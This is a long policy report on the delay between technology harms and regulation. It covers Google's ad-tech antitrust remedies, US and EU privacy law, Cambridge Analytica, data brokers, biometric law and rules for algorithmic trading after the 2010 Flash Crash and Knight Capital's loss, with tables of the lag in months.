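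On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a breakup. In the full opinion, which the court unsealed two weeks later, she called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the main header-bidding software, give publishers more of their data, abandon the pricing rule for the sales in question, and stop Google Ads from favouring its own tools.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, objects that most of these terms were uncontroversial and that Judge Brinkema set a period of six years when the government wanted 15. Montoya also points out that Brinkema saw the threat AI might pose to advertising on ordinary websites as a reason against a breakup. Delay may therefore have weakened the remedy, because a court that decides a case long after the conduct began has to consider whether the market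 will still matter, and a company can benefit from that doubt.

The remedies have had no effect yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* that the two sides filed a draft judgment on 2 October with rival versions of the disputed terms. The judge had not signed it by 6 October. It takes effect 60 days after she does, and her opinion allows about 15 months for implementation, so publishers may not see the full changes until 2028. The judgment covers only display advertisements on the open web, which excludes social media, mobile apps and connected television.

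Appeals could add more time. The Justice Department may still appeal the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. In New York, Google has asked to postpone a trial because of its own appeal, and publishers with their own claims are opposing the request, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

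The European Commission opened its investigation of Google in June 2021 after a complaint from the European Publishers' Council (Karanovic & Partners, *EU Hits Google with EUR 2.95 billion Fine for Abuse of Dominance*). On 5 September 2025, it fined Google €2.95 billion, told it to stop favouring its own services, and gave it 60 days to explain how it would end its conflicts of interest (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). Google said it would appeal (Tamsut, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*, 2025). A year later, a breakup was still undecided, and the American ruling had become another obstacle to one, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026).

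An older European case shows how long an appeal can last. In March 2019 the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over its contracts with websites that used AdSense, another of its advertising services. A court annulled the fine in September 2024. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that the annulment was wrong, but that the fine should be reduced even if the judges agree, according to Rijo's *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine* (2026). More than seven and a half years after the fine, neither side knew whether Google would have to pay.

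### The lag in each case

The table shows the number of months from each starting date to the binding decision. For Google in the United States, the decision date is the date of the remedies ruling, although the final judgment was still unsigned a month later.

| Harm | Clock starts | Binding response | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, EU | Financial Times report, 12 Feb 1996 | Right to refuse cookies, 12 July 2002 | 77 |
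| Tracking, EU | Financial Times report, 12 Feb 1996 | Consent rule, 25 Nov 2009 | 165 |
| Tracking, US | Financial Times report, 12 Feb 1996 | No general federal rule | open, over 369 |
| Meta's legal basis, EU | noyb complaints, 25 May 2018 | Irish decision, 4 Jan 2023 | 55 |
| Housing ads, US: targeting | ProPublica test, 28 Oct 2016 | Washington State agreement, 24 July 2018 | 21 |
| Housing ads, US: delivery | ProPublica test, 28 Oct 2016 | Federal settlement, June 2022 | 68 |
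| Housing ads, US: delivery | Ali study, 3 Apr 2019 | Federal settlement, June 2022 | 39 |
| Political ads, US | Facebook's disclosure, 6 Sept 2017 | Disclaimer rule, 1 Dec 2022 | 63 |
| Political ads, US | Facebook's disclosure, 6 Sept 2017 | Honest Ads Act, not enacted | open, over 110 |
| Political ads, EU | Voluntary code, Oct 2018 | Regulation, 13 Mar 2024 | 65 |
| Google ad technology, US | Harbour's dissent, 20 Dec 2007 | Remedies ruling, 2 Sept 2026 | 224 |
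| Google ad technology, US | Federal lawsuit, Jan 2023 | Remedies ruling, 2 Sept 2026 | 44 |
| Google ad technology, EU | Investigation opened, June 2021 | Fine and order, 5 Sept 2025 | 51 |

The quickest response, on housing, applied a clear, long-standing prohibition to a feature that Facebook could simply remove. The rows that begin with a complaint, a lawsuit or an official step look fairly similar, at about four to five and a half years. Most of the variation comes from the time before such a step, or from cases that led to no binding decision. For Google in the United States, 181 of the 224 months passed before the federal government sued.

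### How self-regulation delayed or replaced rules

American policy on tracking relied on the industry to regulate itself for most of this period. In July 2000 a group of advertising networks, the Network Advertising Initiative, agreed to let people opt out of tailored advertisements. The FTC praised the agreement but still asked Congress for a law to cover companies that had not joined. In October 2001 the agency's new chairman, Timothy Muris, reversed that position, announcing that it was too soon to recommend general privacy legislation and that the FTC would enforce existing laws instead.

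The voluntary scheme soon weakened. At one point its membership fell to two companies, according to a critical 2007 history by the World Privacy Forum. Its opt-out depended on a cookie, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also cancelled their opt-out.

FTC staff next proposed a new set of voluntary principles, on the same day the commissioners cleared the DoubleClick purchase. In 2010 the industry added an icon called AdChoices, which linked to another opt-out page. In a 2012 laboratory study, Pedro Leon and colleagues tested nine privacy tools with 45 people and found serious usability problems in all nine.

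Do Not Track was a simpler proposal, in which the browser would send every site a signal that the user did not want tracking. The FTC supported it in December 2010. Browser makers added the setting quickly, but advertisers and privacy groups could not agree on what a site had to do when it received the signal. In 2012 Microsoft announced that it would switch the signal on by default, and advertising groups said they would ignore it because the user had not made the choice. The working group closed in January 2019 without a standard that companies would follow. That was 18 and a half years after the FTC asked for a law on online profiling.

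Congress might not have passed such a law even without the voluntary schemes. It also failed to pass the Honest Ads Act, which was introduced within six weeks of a more dramatic trigger event. But the schemes gave officials who preferred not to legislate an alternative to cite, and each new scheme restarted the wait.

In the other cases, self-regulation took less time. About a year after Facebook made its promise on housing advertisements, ProPublica showed that it had failed, and Washington State had a binding agreement eight months later. An outsider could check that promise by buying an advertisement, but nobody outside the advertising networks could easily check whether a company had stopped compiling a profile after a user opted out or had only stopped showing advertisements based on it.

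## Data privacy: general laws, the Cambridge Analytica case and data brokers

General privacy laws cover all uses of personal data, not only tracking for advertisements. The United States passed such a law for federal agencies in 1974, less than 18 months after a government committee proposed it. The committee wanted private companies to follow the same rules, but Congress has still not required this.

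### The Privacy Act of 1974

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) asked a committee of officials, computer experts and lawyers to study computerised records about people. Most members did not at first think the problem was urgent, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The HEW Advisory Committee's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* appeared in July 1973. It proposed a federal code for all automated records, public and private, with five principles:

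- No organisation may keep a secret system of personal records.
- People can find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- They can stop an organisation from using their data for a new purpose without their consent.
- They can correct mistakes.
- The organisation must keep the data reliable and take precautions against misuse.

A 1974 Senate bill originally had the same scope and would have created a regulator that could order violators to stop. By September the Senate Committee on Government Operations had removed both features. According to its *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), business groups had complained about the cost and the lack of evidence, and the senators felt they had too little time to draft rules for companies. They ordered a study instead.

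The Senate passed the final text on 17 December and the House passed it a day later, according to EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974*. President Ford signed it on 31 December, 17 months after the HEW report.

Congress moved this quickly largely because of the Watergate scandal, in which the White House had used government files and wiretaps against its opponents. A civil liberties lawyer told the senators that Watergate had been the "symbolic catalyst" for interest in privacy. But the complaints were much older. Army agents had been filing reports on the politics of peaceful civilians for years, and a House subcommittee had held hearings on computers and privacy in July 1966, over a plan for a national data centre. Congress took 101 months from those hearings to pass the law.

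Legislating quickly also caused problems. According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress passed the law "in great haste" in its final week, without the usual conference to reconcile the two chambers' versions. The department says the Act is hard to apply because its language is imprecise and its legislative history is thin. Legislators are still trying to strengthen the rules on federal data, most recently through a bill announced in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

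The choice to leave companies out had some expert support. Alan Westin, who had directed a National Academy of Sciences study of data banks, thought it impractical to regulate tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind. But he also warned that if Congress waited, organisations would build their systems in ways that made later changes extremely expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge's book described six years later. Sweden had already adopted a law in May 1973 that required a licence for computerised personal files, including those of companies. It later relaxed the licensing because of the paperwork, which gives some support to Westin's practical objection.

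### Half a century without a federal law for companies

In July 1977, the Privacy Protection Study Commission published the study Congress had ordered, which called for privacy principles in law for consumer credit, banking, insurance and medical care. Members of Congress introduced about 200 bills in response, but the attempt to cover insurance and medical records failed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Hospitals did not have to follow federal privacy rules for medical records until April 2003, almost 26 years after the commission reported.

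In May 2000, the FTC asked for a law on commercial websites, based on principles it traced to the HEW report of 1973. Three days later, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in legislating but considered no particular bill, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. The FTC was also divided. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle called the agency's report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to giving up on self-regulation. A new chairman dropped the request the next year. By contrast, Congress had passed the children's privacy act just four months after the FTC asked for it.

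Several later bills came closer:

- **2002:** a bill from Senator Ernest Hollings passed the Senate Commerce Committee but went no further.
- **2011:** Senators John Kerry and John McCain introduced a "privacy bill of rights", which never came to a vote.
- **2022:** the American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2, but House leaders did not bring it to the floor.
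- **2024:** the same committee cancelled its vote on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, just before the session was due to start.

The two parties mostly agreed that people should be able to see and delete their data. They disagreed about whether individuals could sue companies, and about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California legislators in particular opposed losing their state's protections, a lawyer told Quinlan. The dispute over preemption has become harder to settle. No state had a comprehensive privacy law in 2000, so preemption would have removed few protections from residents. Now that there are 23 such laws, companies want a single national standard more than ever, and more states could lose protections under one.

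House Republicans proposed the latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and would require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. Democrats and privacy advocates objected that companies could keep collecting any data they disclosed in policies that few people read, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Individuals could not sue under the bill, and it would override every state law on the subjects it covers. Narrower legislation is still possible, because Roll Call reported that the June 2026 House agreement on children's online safety included provisions on privacy and data brokers.

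The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) argues that this rules out federal preemption for at least two years. Rijo also argues that the Democrats can't pass a strong law of their own, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy lists privacy among the new majority's possible priorities for 2027.

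### The European Union's general laws

In 1990, the European Commission proposed a general data protection law for both companies and governments. The EU adopted it as a directive on 24 October 1995 and gave member states three years to write it into national law. The national versions differed, and penalties were often small. Britain's maximum fine was still £500,000 in 2018.

In November 2010 the Commission announced that it would replace the directive. It proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 January 2012, and members of the European Parliament submitted almost 4,000 amendments. The EU adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018, more than six years after the proposal. Regulators can now fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR covers personal data regardless of the technology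 used to process it, so Italy could use it against ChatGPT in 2023 without a new law.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites' use of outside technology companies for EU visitors fell by 15% within a week of the start date, but returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. One plausible reason is that websites initially feared large fines and then saw few of them.

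Fines for the biggest companies took years, partly because of how the GDPR assigns cross-border cases. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads the case, and the other regulators can object. For many American technology companies, the lead regulator is Ireland's. It did not issue a cross-border fine against any of them until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach late.

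Similar complaints that noyb filed about Google and Meta in May 2018 suggest that this procedure slows cases considerably. France's regulator could handle the Google complaint alone, because Google's Irish office did not yet control the relevant decisions, and it fined Google €50 million in under eight months. The Meta complaints went through Ireland and took 55 months. The cases weren't identical, though, and France's regulator may simply have been more willing to impose a fine.

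The longest case began before the GDPR. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded noyb, complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The dispute went to the EU's highest court twice. In May 2023, almost ten years after the complaint, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers within five months. The Commission approved a new data agreement with the United States seven weeks later, so Meta never had to suspend the transfers.

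In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation that will generally give regulators 12 to 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, with extensions for complex ones. These deadlines apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect.

Also in November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening some of the GDPR's duties. Companies would have to report only serious data breaches to regulators, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do it. A more disputed amendment concerns what counts as personal data. The GDPR would not cover information held by a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person it is about, even if another company could identify them. The Commission says this clarifies recent court rulings. noyb objects that it would exempt many advertising companies and data brokers, which often track people by a code number rather than by name.

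### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it, most of them for a small payment. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends, so the quiz gathered information on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never used it. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that claimed to predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. Facebook's rules banned that transfer, but Kogan had collected the data through a feature that Facebook offered to any developer.

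Officials had known about the feature for years. Canada's privacy commissioner found in July 2009 that Facebook gave app developers too much access to the data of users and their friends. The FTC described the same access in a 2011 complaint about Facebook's privacy promises. The resulting order, which became final in August 2012, banned Facebook from misleading users about who could obtain their data and required an outside assessment every two years. Facebook closed the feature to most apps in the spring of 2015, after Kogan had finished collecting data.

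On 11 December 2015, Harry Davies reported in The Guardian that Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using data that Cambridge Analytica had taken from tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook removed the app that had collected the data and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted it, but did not inform the users. The Intercept published a further account in March 2017, estimating that data had been taken from 30 million people. That year PwC, the accounting firm that assessed Facebook's privacy controls under the FTC's order, reported that they were working. In May 2017, Britain's data regulator opened an inquiry into the political use of personal data, but no American regulator announced an investigation.

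The Observer and The New York Times published a new account on 17 March 2018. Its source was Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who gave his name and supplied documents. The companies and the method of collection were the same as in the 2015 reporting, but the newspapers now put the number of people whose data was collected at 50 million. They also connected Cambridge Analytica to Donald Trump, who was by then president, while the earlier reporting had connected it to Ted Cruz, who had lost.

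This time officials responded quickly. British investigators searched Cambridge Analytica's offices on 23 March, and the FTC confirmed on 26 March that it was investigating Facebook. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress in April, and Cambridge Analytica closed in May. In October Britain fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law.

On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. The settlement also covered other conduct, such as targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had provided for security. Facebook had to create a privacy committee on its board, and Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the order left Facebook's advertising business alone. On the same day, the SEC announced a separate $100 million settlement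 over Facebook's statements to investors. For more than two years after it knew of a real case of data misuse, Facebook had told them that misuse was only a possibility.

The penalty came 43 months after the Guardian report but only 16 months after the 2018 disclosures. The FTC did not need a new law during that time, because it could already seek penalties for breaches of its 2012 order. Secrecy also explains little of the delay, since Facebook staff had first raised concerns about Cambridge Analytica in September 2015, only three months before the first press report.

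The trigger event drew attention to the case but did little to show that the harm was serious. Many people believed that psychological profiles had swung an election, but there is little evidence that they did. Britain's regulator concluded in October 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common techniques, and that some of the company's own staff doubted its marketing claims. Taking the data without consent was still wrong, but Facebook had closed the feature that allowed it almost three years before the public became angry.

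### California's privacy law

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law on 28 June 2018, 103 days after the disclosures. The scandal was one reason. Another was a campaign that Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had begun in 2017 to put a privacy law to the state's voters. He had collected 629,000 signatures, and offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed a similar law by 28 June, the last day for changing the ballot. They passed one in a week. Companies preferred a statute because legislators can amend one more easily than a measure that voters have approved.

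The scandal probably weakened the opposition, since Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the ballot measure in April 2018. But the legislature acted on that particular day because of the ballot deadline.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets Californians find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and opt out of its sale. It took effect on 1 January 2020, and that November voters strengthened it and created a dedicated privacy agency. The state announced its first penalty under the act, $1.2 million from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in August 2022, more than four years after the act passed.

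### Breach notification

California also adopted the first state law requiring organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their data. In April 2002 hackers broke into a state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including the state's legislators. The employees learned of the breach weeks later. The legislators passed the law by September, and it applied from 1 July 2003.

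Other states mostly waited until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as customers. At first it notified only Californians, because only California required it to. Officials elsewhere demanded that their residents be notified too, and many states soon passed notification laws. Alabama became the fiftieth state to do so on 28 March 2018, fifteen and a half years after California. Congress has never passed a general notification law.

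Because states adopted breach disclosure laws gradually, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this using identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Most victims never complain to the FTC, and a notification may make them more likely to do so, which would hide part of the benefit. An earlier version, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect, so states that waited for good evidence would have waited until most others had acted.

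### Data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people they usually have no direct dealings with. The FTC examined nine of them in a report of 27 May 2014. One held 3,000 pieces of information on nearly every American consumer. Brokers also sorted people into marketing groups, including poorer city residents and people interested in diabetes. The FTC asked Congress to require a central website where people could identify the brokers and opt out.

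Congress did not do so, but in April 2024 it banned brokers from selling sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as part of a package on foreign aid and national security. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed using its existing authority to treat many brokers as credit reporting agencies, which have had to follow federal rules since 1970. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025 under a new administration.

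States first required data brokers to register, Vermont in 2018 and California in 2019. People could then see which companies to contact, but they still had to write to hundreds of them. California's Delete Act of 10 October 2023 replaced those letters with a single request, which people could make on the state's website from 1 January 2026. Brokers have had to check the list of requests at least every 45 days since 1 August 2026 and delete the data of anyone they can match. A broker that ignores a request faces a fine of $200 a day for each person.

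The system closely resembles what the FTC had suggested twelve years earlier, although the law exempts public records and data that credit reporting rules already cover. Representative Frank Pallone was referring to this system when he warned at the hearing on the SECURE Data Act that the federal bill would end one-step deletion.

### Illinois and biometric data

Illinois regulated fingerprints and face scans before most companies used them. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had tested its system in the state and went bankrupt in late 2007. Customers did not know who might buy their fingerprints, and they could not replace them as they could a credit card number. The Biometric Information Privacy Act became law on 3 October 2008. Under the Act, companies need written consent to collect such data and may not sell it. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation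 and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

The legislators were thinking of fingerprint payments in grocery shops and school cafeterias, but they wrote the law to include scans of "face geometry". Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photographs in December 2010, more than two years after the law passed. Illinois users sued in 2015, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in a settlement that a judge approved in February 2021. That November, the company announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion face templates worldwide.

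Although the law was adopted early, the first class settlement under it, with a tanning salon chain, came in December 2016, just over eight years after it took effect. Lawsuits then multiplied, many of them against employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that each scan could be a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 legislators limited damages to one award per person. The law shows that a legislature can act before a technology spreads if it can identify the danger, but a penalty written for a few pilot projects became extreme when thousands of workers scanned their fingers every day.

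### The lag for each harm

The table shows how many months passed from each starting date until a binding response was adopted and until it took effect. For the FTC's Facebook order, the announcement of the settlement counts as adoption, and the order took effect when a judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

| Harm | Clock starts | Response | Months to adoption | Months to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
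| Federal records, US | House hearings, July 1966 | Privacy Act | 101 | 110 |
| Federal records, US | HEW report, July 1973 | Privacy Act | 17 | 26 |
| Commercial data, US | HEW report, July 1973 | None | open, over 640 | open |
| Commercial data, US | FTC request, 22 May 2000 | None | open, over 318 | open |
| Commercial data, EU | Commission's plan, Nov 2010 | GDPR | 65 | 90 |
| Facebook apps, US | Guardian report, 11 Dec 2015 | FTC order | 43 | 52 |
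| Facebook apps, US | Disclosures, 17 Mar 2018 | FTC order | 16 | 25 |
| Commercial data, California | Guardian report, 11 Dec 2015 | State privacy law | 30 | 48 |
| Commercial data, California | Disclosures, 17 Mar 2018 | State privacy law | 3 | 21 |
| Data breaches, California | Payroll hack, Apr 2002 | State notification law | 5 | 14 |
| Data breaches, all states | Payroll hack, Apr 2002 | Fiftieth state law | 191 | 194 |
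| Data brokers, California | FTC report, 27 May 2014 | Delete Act | 112 | 146 |
| Biometric data, Illinois | Pay By Touch bankruptcy, Dec 2007 | Biometric law | 10 | 10 |

The GDPR figures are minimums, because companies had been collecting data on Europeans for decades before the Commission announced its plan. The data broker figures combine a federal report with a state law, so they apply only to Californians. In most other states, people still have to contact each broker separately.

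## Algorithmic trading: crashes, faulty software and speed advantages

Almost every rule on computerised trading that American market regulators adopted after 2009 relied on powers they already had, but their response times still varied widely. The SEC approved trading pauses 35 days after the Flash Crash of May 2010, but another rule it proposed that May took 14 years to carry out. It has never finalised a ban it proposed in 2009.

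### How computers trade

Algorithmic trading can be slow. A pension fund might use a program to sell a large holding in small pieces over a day, so the sale doesn't push the price down.

High-frequency trading is a much faster kind of algorithmic trading. The firms trade with their own money, often hold a position for seconds or less, and end most days with almost no holdings. Many of them act as intermediaries. They might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, earning the difference, known as the spread, for dealing with anyone who wants to trade immediately. By 2010 common estimates put high-frequency trading at half or more of all US share trading. Most of these firms had no duty to keep trading when prices fell.

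### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about European government debt that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index, so selling it protects an investor who owns shares against a fall in the market.

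The company's algorithm aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time. This time it took 20 minutes, according to the joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, as quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

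High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then started selling them to one another. Every resale added to the trading volume, and the algorithm responded to higher volume by selling faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the amount available that morning.

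At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still submit or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. they had nearly recovered. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, although one episode can't prove it.

Individual shares kept falling after the pause. Many firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved unusually far, and some withdrew from the market while staff checked the data for errors. Sell orders then met "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurd prices, such as a penny a share, which market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their starting levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. The Dow Jones index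 had dropped nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved differently that afternoon. The study used records of every account in the E-mini market, more than 15,000, to identify the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts. As a group, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their trading also had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the previous three days.

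If that is right, trading habits that caused no obvious trouble on a calm day were enough to leave the market short of buyers when one seller was in a hurry. The crash needed no malfunction or sudden change of strategy. The joint report doesn't independently support this account, because it drew partly on an early version of the same analysis. The study also covers only futures, so it can't explain why some shares traded for a penny.

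In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors named another possible cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with "spoofing", which meant trying to push the price down by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He had done this on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

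### From trading pauses to price bands

Official recognition took 12 days. Staff of the SEC and CFTC published preliminary findings on 18 May, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). The same day, the SEC (2010) announced that the exchanges were filing their proposal to pause trading in individual stocks. The SEC approved the pauses 23 days later.

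The agencies released their full findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), 112 days after the SEC imposed five-minute trading pauses. The SEC could act before the crash was fully explained because a pause works the same way whatever makes the price move, and because the rule was a trial that the agency could let expire. On 10 September the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to the stocks in the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds. In November it banned stub quotes.

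The evidence could also reasonably be dated earlier, to January 2010, when the SEC asked in a review of market structure whether similar strategies at many high-frequency firms could fail together and cause large price swings. The pauses came four months after that review.

The first version was flawed because it paused trading only after a bad trade had moved the price. In June 2010 mistaken trades roughly doubled the price of the Washington Post Company's shares and set off the first pause. The SEC approved a better design on 31 May 2012, which took effect on 8 April 2013. Exchanges now calculate a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and reject trades outside it. The band is 5% either side for the most heavily traded securities and 10% for most others, and it doubles around the market's open and close, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash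 Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The permanent remedy thus took 24 months to adopt and 35 to apply, but investors had the temporary one in the meantime.

The SEC was also building on an old remedy in 2010, the trading halt. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6% in a day, and automated selling made the fall worse. Many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling more futures as prices dropped. A presidential commission recommended coordinated trading halts in January 1988, and exchanges introduced them that October, a year after the crash.

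Those market-wide halts did not take effect on 6 May 2010, as the SEC acknowledged when it approved the new pauses. The Dow had fallen about 9%, short of the 10% threshold for the first halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. In 2012 the SEC lowered the thresholds from 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%, and based them on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

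### How the safeguards performed

The price bands had their first serious test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They couldn't do this reliably because exchanges kept pausing trading in the funds or the shares they held, and many large stocks had opened late. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 26%, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

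The price bands had prevented trades at a penny, but the trading pauses made many funds harder to price. Exchanges later changed how they reopened a stock after a pause.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four separate days, and each time the market-wide rule stopped trading for 15 minutes. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. The halts did not cause a repeat of the chaos of 2010, and a group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that they had worked as intended. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without it.

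China's experience with trading halts shows how much their settings matter. In January 2016 its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had a strong reason to sell before the market reached the second. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it.

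### Pre-trade checks and Knight Capital

A pause limits the damage after a bad order reaches the market, but the SEC also wanted brokers to stop such orders before they got there. On 13 January 2010 it proposed that any broker with direct access to an exchange run automatic checks and block orders that exceed a financial limit or look like mistakes. It adopted the rule on 3 November, and the main duties applied from 14 July 2011. The SEC adopted the rule six months after the Flash Crash but had proposed it almost four months before the crash, so the crash can't have been the original reason for it.

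Knight Capital, a large trading firm, was subject to this rule when it lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, so on the eighth server the switch turned Power Peg back on.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when these had filled the original. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg never stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error,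 but nobody acted on them.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the rule on pre-trade checks. The rule's main duties had taken effect 27 months earlier. The agency found that Knight had a limit on the account that held the unwanted shares but had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so the limit did not work.

Regulators had already seen failures at exchanges. In May 2012 Nasdaq's software disrupted the first day of trading in Facebook's shares. The SEC proposed a broader rule on technology in March 2013 and adopted it on 19 November 2014, 27 months after Knight's loss. The rule required exchanges, clearing houses and large trading venues to test their systems, prepare backups and report serious failures, mostly from November 2015. It replaced a voluntary programme that the SEC had started in 1989, after the previous crash.

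Knight's loss made the new rule more urgent but did not determine its contents. The rule did not cover brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### The audit trail

Investigators needed nearly five months to explain the Flash Crash, partly because each market kept its own records. On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to follow every order in US stocks and options from start to finish. It adopted the rule on 11 July 2012 and approved a detailed plan on 15 November 2016, according to the Federal Register (2024). According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges and FINRA did not report that the system was complete until 15 July 2024, 170 months after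 the crash.

The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, many of them competitors, to design the database together, hire a contractor and divide the bill. Their first contractor missed its deadline, and they replaced it in 2019. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but by 2024 the system was receiving 154 trillion. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of $55.8 million, but the exchanges' original 2025 budget was over $248 million. Spending cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

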